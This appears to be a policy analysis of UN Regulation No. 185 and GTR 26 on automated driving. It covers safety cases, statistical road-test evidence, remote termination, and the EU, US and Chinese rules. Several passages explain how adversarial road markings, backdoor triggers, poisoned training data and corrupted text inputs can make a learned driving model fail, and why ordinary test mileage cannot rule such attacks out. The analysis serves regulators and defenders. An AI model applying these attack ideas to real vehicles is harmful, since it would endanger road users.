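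## UN Regulation No. 185 and the safety case for automated driving

UN Regulations No. 155 and No. 156 apply whether a person or a computer is driving. UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) applies only to vehicles that can do all of the driving themselves at least some of the time. It requires the manufacturer to provide a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe. The safety case can use failure rates from millions of kilometres of driving, so it does not depend on a complete list of what a trained model might do. This is an advantage over a list of threats, but failure rates are much better evidence of safety against accidents than against attacks.

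### One set of requirements under two agreements

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved R185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) on 24 June 2026. Their technical requirements are meant to match. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that two texts were necessary because the countries involved belong to different treaties.

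| | R185 | GTR 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Typical users | EU, Japan, South Korea | United States, China, Canada |
| Legal effect | Binding on countries that apply it, which recognise each other's approvals | A template that each country decides whether and how to adopt |
| Who reviews the safety case | Type-approval authority | Assessor that the country designates |

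Both apply from Level 3 of the automation scale, where the driver may stop watching the road in certain conditions but must take over when asked. R185 covers cars, buses, vans, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. It does not cover Tesla's and XPENG's supervised systems, and so excludes most of the learned controllers that people can buy today.

R185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives the treaty's members six months to object. R185 takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an estimate of about a month, but the formal notice is the better authority. GTR 26 has been in the treaty's registry since the day of the vote. Twelve parties voted for it, including the United States, China and the EU, while Albania, Azerbaijan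 and Tunisia abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

According to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), R185 gives countries a common basis for their own approvals, but an approval under it does not automatically allow a driverless car on public roads.

### From the management system to the safety case

Suppose a company wants approval for a driverless taxi in which one trained model turns camera images into a path. The company first has to describe the operational design domain, the conditions in which the taxi may drive itself. These might be the streets of one city, day and night, at up to 60 km/h and without snow.

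The company also needs a safety management system, a set of processes for controlling safety from development through use on the road. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's account of the draft GTR from early 2026, describes periodic audits by independent people inside and outside the company.

Testing combines simulation, closed tracks and public roads. The company has to show that its simulator is credible, and the authority can ask for demonstrations or further tests. The simulator's credibility matters more for a trained model than for conventional code because a model may react to small differences between rendered and real images. One of the patches that Wong and colleagues tried in a simulator worked only after they corrected its colours for the simulated light.

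The safety case connects all this evidence to the claim that the taxi poses no unreasonable risk. A small part of the argument might run as follows:

1. The taxi notices pedestrians at night early enough to stop.
2. The evidence is 200,000 simulated encounters and 3,000 on a track.
3. The simulated encounters count because the model made the same errors on the track as in a simulated copy of it.
4. The track counts because its lighting covers the range found in the city.

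An assessor can challenge any step of this argument, for instance by asking about streets darker than the test track. ISO/PAS 8800 uses the same kind of argument for a single AI component, but this one covers the whole driving system.

The standard of comparison is a competent and careful human driver. The requirements for driving are mostly qualitative and set no permitted number of collisions per million kilometres. Sidley quotes one such requirement from the draft GTR: "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum in March 2026 that both texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and later monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026).

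This leaves a lot to the assessor. A July 2026 proposal for the accompanying guidance would have manufacturers explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would do. Britain reported in September that some of R185's requirements have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa (GlobalAutoRegs). The guidance went through nearly 60 change requests over the summer, and its drafting group was aiming for adoption in March 2027. The regulation may therefore be in force for the first applicants before the guidance on interpreting it is adopted.

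### Thirty million kilometres without a failure

UN Regulation No. 155 requires an exhaustive risk assessment, which a team can complete only if it can list the risks. In a safety case, the team can instead argue that serious failures of all kinds, including kinds nobody has thought of, are rare in total.

The rule that n tests without a failure put the failure rate below about 3/n also applies to kilometres driven, if failures occur independently at a constant rate. To support a claim of less than one serious failure in 10 million kilometres with 95 percent confidence, the company needs to drive about 30 million kilometres without one. A hundred test cars that each drive 500 kilometres a day would take 600 days. The software would also have to stay the same throughout, or the company would have to argue that results from the old version still apply to the new one.

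The test does not require anyone to explain the model's weights or list the pixel patterns that confuse it. If an odd shadow makes the model swerve often enough to matter, this will probably happen during the test. Because developers cannot list a learned controller's mistakes in advance, the test provides stronger evidence for such a controller than a threat list does.

R185 still relies partly on lists. Inside Global Tech expects regulators to audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, so someone must still identify those conditions in advance. But road tests or later service may reveal a scenario missing from the list, while a threat left out of a TARA may never be tested.

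The calculation is valid only if the taxis meet each kind of situation about as often after approval as they did during the test. Ordinary traffic roughly satisfies this condition if the test cars used the same streets in the same weather. But an attacker has a strong incentive to make situations that were rare in the test more common.

### One input, chosen or met by chance

Suppose a worn arrow beside a tar repair of a particular shape makes the taxi steer into the next lane every time. This combination appears by chance once in 10 million kilometres.

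Suppose a combination of conditions that makes the car swerve occurs on average once every 10 million kilometres. A test of 3 million kilometres has a 74 percent chance of never meeting it, since e^(−0.3) is about 0.74. After 30 million kilometres, the chance is still 5 percent. If the company finds nothing and puts 2,000 taxis on the road, each driving 250 kilometres a day, the fleet covers 500,000 kilometres a day and meets the combination about once every 20 days. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often the swerve ends in a crash, which the company can estimate.

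Suppose someone paints the same arrow and patch on a one-kilometre stretch of road that 300 of these taxis use each day. By chance, one of them would meet this combination there about once in 90 years. With the paint in place, every taxi that passes swerves until somebody stops them, up to 300 on the first day.

The taxi and its weights are unchanged. What has changed is how often the situation occurs, and a short calculation shows why this makes the measured rate so uninformative. Treat each kilometre as one situation x. The failure rate in ordinary driving is

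R = Σ p(x) ℓ(x)

where p(x) is the share of kilometres on which x occurs and ℓ(x) is 1 if the taxi fails in that situation and 0 if it does not. Road tests estimate R. An attacker replaces p with another distribution q, so the failure rate under attack is

A = Σ q(x) ℓ(x)

If M is the largest value of q(x)/p(x), then A can be at most M × R. Some attackers can achieve only a modest M. For example, an attacker who sends false congestion reports might divert the taxis through difficult junctions 100 times as often as usual. If no situation becomes more than 100 times as frequent, the failure rate can rise at most a hundredfold, and the company's road tests still provide a useful limit.

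With the painted arrow, the attacker raises the frequency of one situation from one in 10 million passes to every pass. M is 10 million and R is one in 10 million, so A is at most 1, which allows the taxi to fail on every pass. A backdoor is worse because its trigger may never appear in ordinary driving. In that case, p(x) is zero and no finite M exists, so no amount of ordinary driving without a failure can rule out an attack that always works.

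Making the taxi safer on average may not help much against an attacker either. Suppose there are ten such combinations, each as rare as the arrow, and retraining removes nine. The accidental failure rate falls by 90 percent. An attacker may need longer to find the tenth combination, but the attack then works as well as before.

The company can collect statistics about attacks if it samples attacks instead of ordinary driving. If it makes 300 independent attempts with one method of designing road patches and none succeeds, it can be 95 percent confident that the method works less than 1 percent of the time under the conditions it tested. This result is useful in a safety case, but it does not cover a better method of designing patches, and someone will probably publish one during the life of the car.

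A limit that holds for every input, such as a monitor's limit on steering commands, avoids the problem as long as the monitor's measurements are correct. The safety case for the taxi could therefore rely on the failure rate for ordinary driving and on a proven steering limit for attacks, with a separate argument about the harm still possible within that limit. That argument is the difficult part, because a car can leave its lane without sharp steering.

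A manufacturer might reasonably object to a requirement of complete safety under attack, because human drivers are also vulnerable to sabotage and are still allowed on the road. Even a very careful driver can crash if someone moves a warning sign or sets up a false diversion. The objection is weaker for a road patch that people take for dirt, because a competent driver would drive over it and stay in the lane. Applying the human benchmark to individual attacks would give the assessor a fairly clear question, which is whether the attack would also mislead a competent driver. If the benchmark were applied only to average crash rates, a large number of prevented accidents could outweigh a weakness that anyone with paint can exploit.

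### Reports after the first failure

The manufacturer has to monitor the vehicles in service, investigate relevant events and report them to the authority. Each vehicle also stores data about its automated driving and protects the data against unauthorised access and manipulation. These measures can reveal an attack that was not anticipated in testing, but usually only after it has succeeded at least once.

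Crashes are too rare to be the only sign of a safety problem. The European Commission presented a study of indicators that might give earlier warning, based on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, so it would rank a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832.

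Those indicators are only as accurate as the distances used to calculate them. In the simulated attack on openpilot by Chen and colleagues, a vehicle 20 metres ahead appeared to be 58 metres away. A car that calculated its indicators from that figure would report a comfortable gap until it hit the vehicle ahead. The stored data would be more useful if they included a measurement from a sensor that the driving model does not use.

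Driverless taxis also lack the evidence that supervised cars get from driver takeovers. When a person suddenly takes the wheel, the log shows that something was wrong, even if the model did not detect it. Operators of driverless taxis have to find near-misses another way, for example by looking for many small deviations at the same place.

### Cybersecurity in the text

In September 2025, while the working group was drafting the regulations, Britain proposed one annex on cybersecurity and another on software updates, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. On 16 October Britain submitted joint draft provisions on both subjects, and in November it proposed deleting a paragraph on the validation of software updates.

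Accounts of the later drafts say little about cybersecurity. Inside Global Tech's overview from May 2026 covers it in one clause, which says that systems must "incorporate cybersecurity and software update capabilities". *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, lists six groups of provisions in the January draft of the GTR, ranging from driving performance to monitoring after release. None of the six is about cybersecurity. This suggests that cybersecurity ended up with a smaller role, at least in the GTR, than the two British annexes would have given it.

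R185 covers cybersecurity only briefly, but this does limited harm because a new car in the EU also needs approval under Regulations No. 155 and No. 156. Those regulations still don't fully cover learned controllers. An assessor could try to close these gaps through the safety case, by refusing to accept that the risk is reasonable while the manufacturer has no evidence about poisoned data or altered road markings. That would be a sensible use of a broadly worded requirement, but another authority might interpret it differently.

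A country can adopt GTR 26 without having anything like Regulation No. 155. In that case, the manufacturer would have to address attacks mainly in the safety case.

The rules on updates are also unfinished. The work programme for the next phase includes "system updates and thresholds", which could define how much a retrained model may change before earlier evidence no longer applies. Regulation No. 156 leaves that decision to the manufacturer. Draft amendments from that phase are due by January 2029.

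### A remote command to stop the fleet

Remote termination is a command that disables an automated driving feature until the command is withdrawn. According to an April 2026 proposal for the next version, the draft of R185 referred to remote functions 19 times but defined only remote termination (GlobalAutoRegs).

The command lets the company act before it can fix a learned controller. Once the company learns of the painted arrow, it may need weeks to retrain the model, test it and get any necessary approval, but it can switch the feature off in every taxi on the same day. Going back to an earlier version of the model would not help if that version has the same weakness.

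An intruder on the company's server could use the remote termination command to stop many vehicles at once without knowing anything about the driving model. Britain lists remote termination among the events that can put a vehicle into a "mitigated risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. A Canadian paper gives a parking space, the hard shoulder and the vehicle's own lane as examples of where it might stop. If two thousand taxis stopped in their lanes at once, they would block a city, and some could be hit from behind.

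The company can reduce this risk with conventional methods. It could require two people to sign the command, have each taxi verify both signatures, and send the command to one district at a time unless the danger is immediate. These measures are easy to specify and test. For example, a tester can send a taxi an unsigned command and check that the taxi rejects it.

Other remote functions may be harder to secure. Britain distinguishes remote driving, in which a person drives the vehicle, from remote assistance, in which a person sends information and the automated system keeps driving. If a trained model receives that information as text or as a suggested path, whoever controls the channel can influence the model's output with properly signed messages. Teymoorianfard and colleagues showed that corrupted text alone can change a driving model's path. Britain suggested agreeing on the terms first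 and possibly developing new requirements later.

### End-to-end models and their suppliers

Sidley notes that the draft GTR prescribes no particular technology. The mandate for the next phase is also for technology-neutral rules based on performance. The same requirements therefore apply whether a manufacturer uses hand-written code, a modular design or one large model.

In October 2026 Japan asked whether that is enough for end-to-end systems. It acknowledged that they respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on expensive detailed maps. It was concerned that outsiders can see little of how such a model makes decisions, that its behaviour may be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may not find the root cause of an accident. Japan proposed to identify the issues, discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the text.

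The last of Japan's concerns matters for security as well as safety. An investigator who cannot establish why a taxi left its lane may also be unable to tell whether somebody caused it deliberately. The company would then not know whether to retrain the model on unusual road markings, search the training data for a backdoor, or report an attack to the police.

Buying the automated driving system from another firm adds a complication. Britain and its approval authority, the VCA, have discussed letting suppliers obtain approval for such a system on its own, as they already can for lights and tyres. Independent auditors would then examine the system once rather than for every type of car. But Britain and the VCA listed withheld information and unclear legal responsibility among the difficulties. Both would be serious if the carmaker needed the supplier's training records to investigate a suspected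 backdoor. In their paper, they also suggested keeping validation in the actual vehicle, which makes sense for a model that uses camera images, because its results may depend on where the camera is mounted.

### A frame of reference for auditors

An assessor reading a safety case for a trained model has to judge how the company collected its data, trained the model and chose the tests. According to UNECE, Britain and Germany proposed the UN working group on artificial intelligence because authorities had no frame of reference for these judgments, even though manufacturers were already presenting them with vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions. The two countries also doubted whether general AI laws, which some regions were writing for all industries, would suit cars.

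They asked the group to review existing standards and research, write guidance on best practice, report back and consider whether more was necessary. The EU's representative insisted that the result should not prejudge whether binding rules would follow. When the World Forum revised the group's terms of reference in March 2026, Sweden supported the new version but said that authorities and their technical services would eventually need clarity on how to assess AI.

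The guidance is still in preparation, and it may not provide that clarity. Drafting instructions summarised by GlobalAutoRegs divide the document into an introduction, uses and benefits, risks, and risk management. They call for an explanation of how risk management works under different approval systems, in language that is conceptual rather than prescriptive. Countries with very different laws can more easily agree on such a text. It will give auditors a useful vocabulary and list of topics, but probably no minimum for how thoroughly a company must search for poisoned images.

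The Netherlands made a more practical proposal in October 2026. Manufacturers would run an AI management system alongside the systems they already have for safety, cybersecurity and updates. It would cover data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring in use, and an authority would audit the processes. An auditor could ask who can add images to the training set and what happens when two labels conflict, even if nobody can interpret the trained model's weights.

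The proposal is also meant to avoid product-specific AI test procedures and renewed approval when a model changes. This aim is questionable because a company with excellent processes can still produce a poisoned model if the bad data look normal, and a retrained model can fail where the old one worked. Process audits would be useful alongside tests of each model but would not adequately replace them.

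### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts to exploit their weaknesses. It lists data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components and adversarial examples, none of which Regulation No. 155 names, and calls for measures against them where appropriate. For the taxi's driving model, this would directly require examining the training images and testing the model on altered road markings.

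Article 15 of the Act does not apply to the taxi directly, because the Act exempts products covered by certain older EU laws, including the law on vehicle type approval, from nearly all of its requirements. But when the EU writes new technical rules under those vehicle laws, it has to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. The European Commission (2026) amended its approval rules for automated driving in March, and a future amendment of that kind could apply Article 15 to carmakers. Until one does, an authority cannot refuse to approve a car because its maker ignored Article 15.

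The Omnibus, the EU's 2026 package of changes to the Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The delay makes little difference to carmakers because most of those duties do not apply directly to type-approved vehicles.

The exemption has a sound basis, since two sets of rules for one braking function could conflict, and vehicle authorities know more about brakes than a general AI regulator does. The drawback is that the general law identifies the right attacks, while the more specific law for cars does not yet do so.

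### The United States and China

The United States voted for GTR 26 but does not have to adopt it. NHTSA explains that a country is expected to start a national process and to notify the World Forum if it cannot incorporate the text. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not turn it into binding rules, partly because federal safety standards must be specific and objective, which a safety case is not. American manufacturers also certify their own vehicles, so no authority reviews the safety case before sale. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and taking comments until July 2027. The fifteen possible chapters include safety cases, management systems and remote assistance, but none has cybersecurity in its title. NHTSA's separate guidance on vehicle cybersecurity is also voluntary.

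China's mandatory cybersecurity standard, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026 and is due to cover existing types from 2028. Like Regulation No. 155, it requires a management system, but it adds technical requirements and test methods for external connections, communications, software updates and data. These additions make it easier to enforce against an unsigned update or an open port, but an altered road marking is as hard to classify as under Regulation No. 155. China is also preparing national rules for automated driving. Its representative described them as based on the draft GTR with more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). More detailed tests would make approvals more consistent, but developers could more easily train a controller to pass a fixed set.
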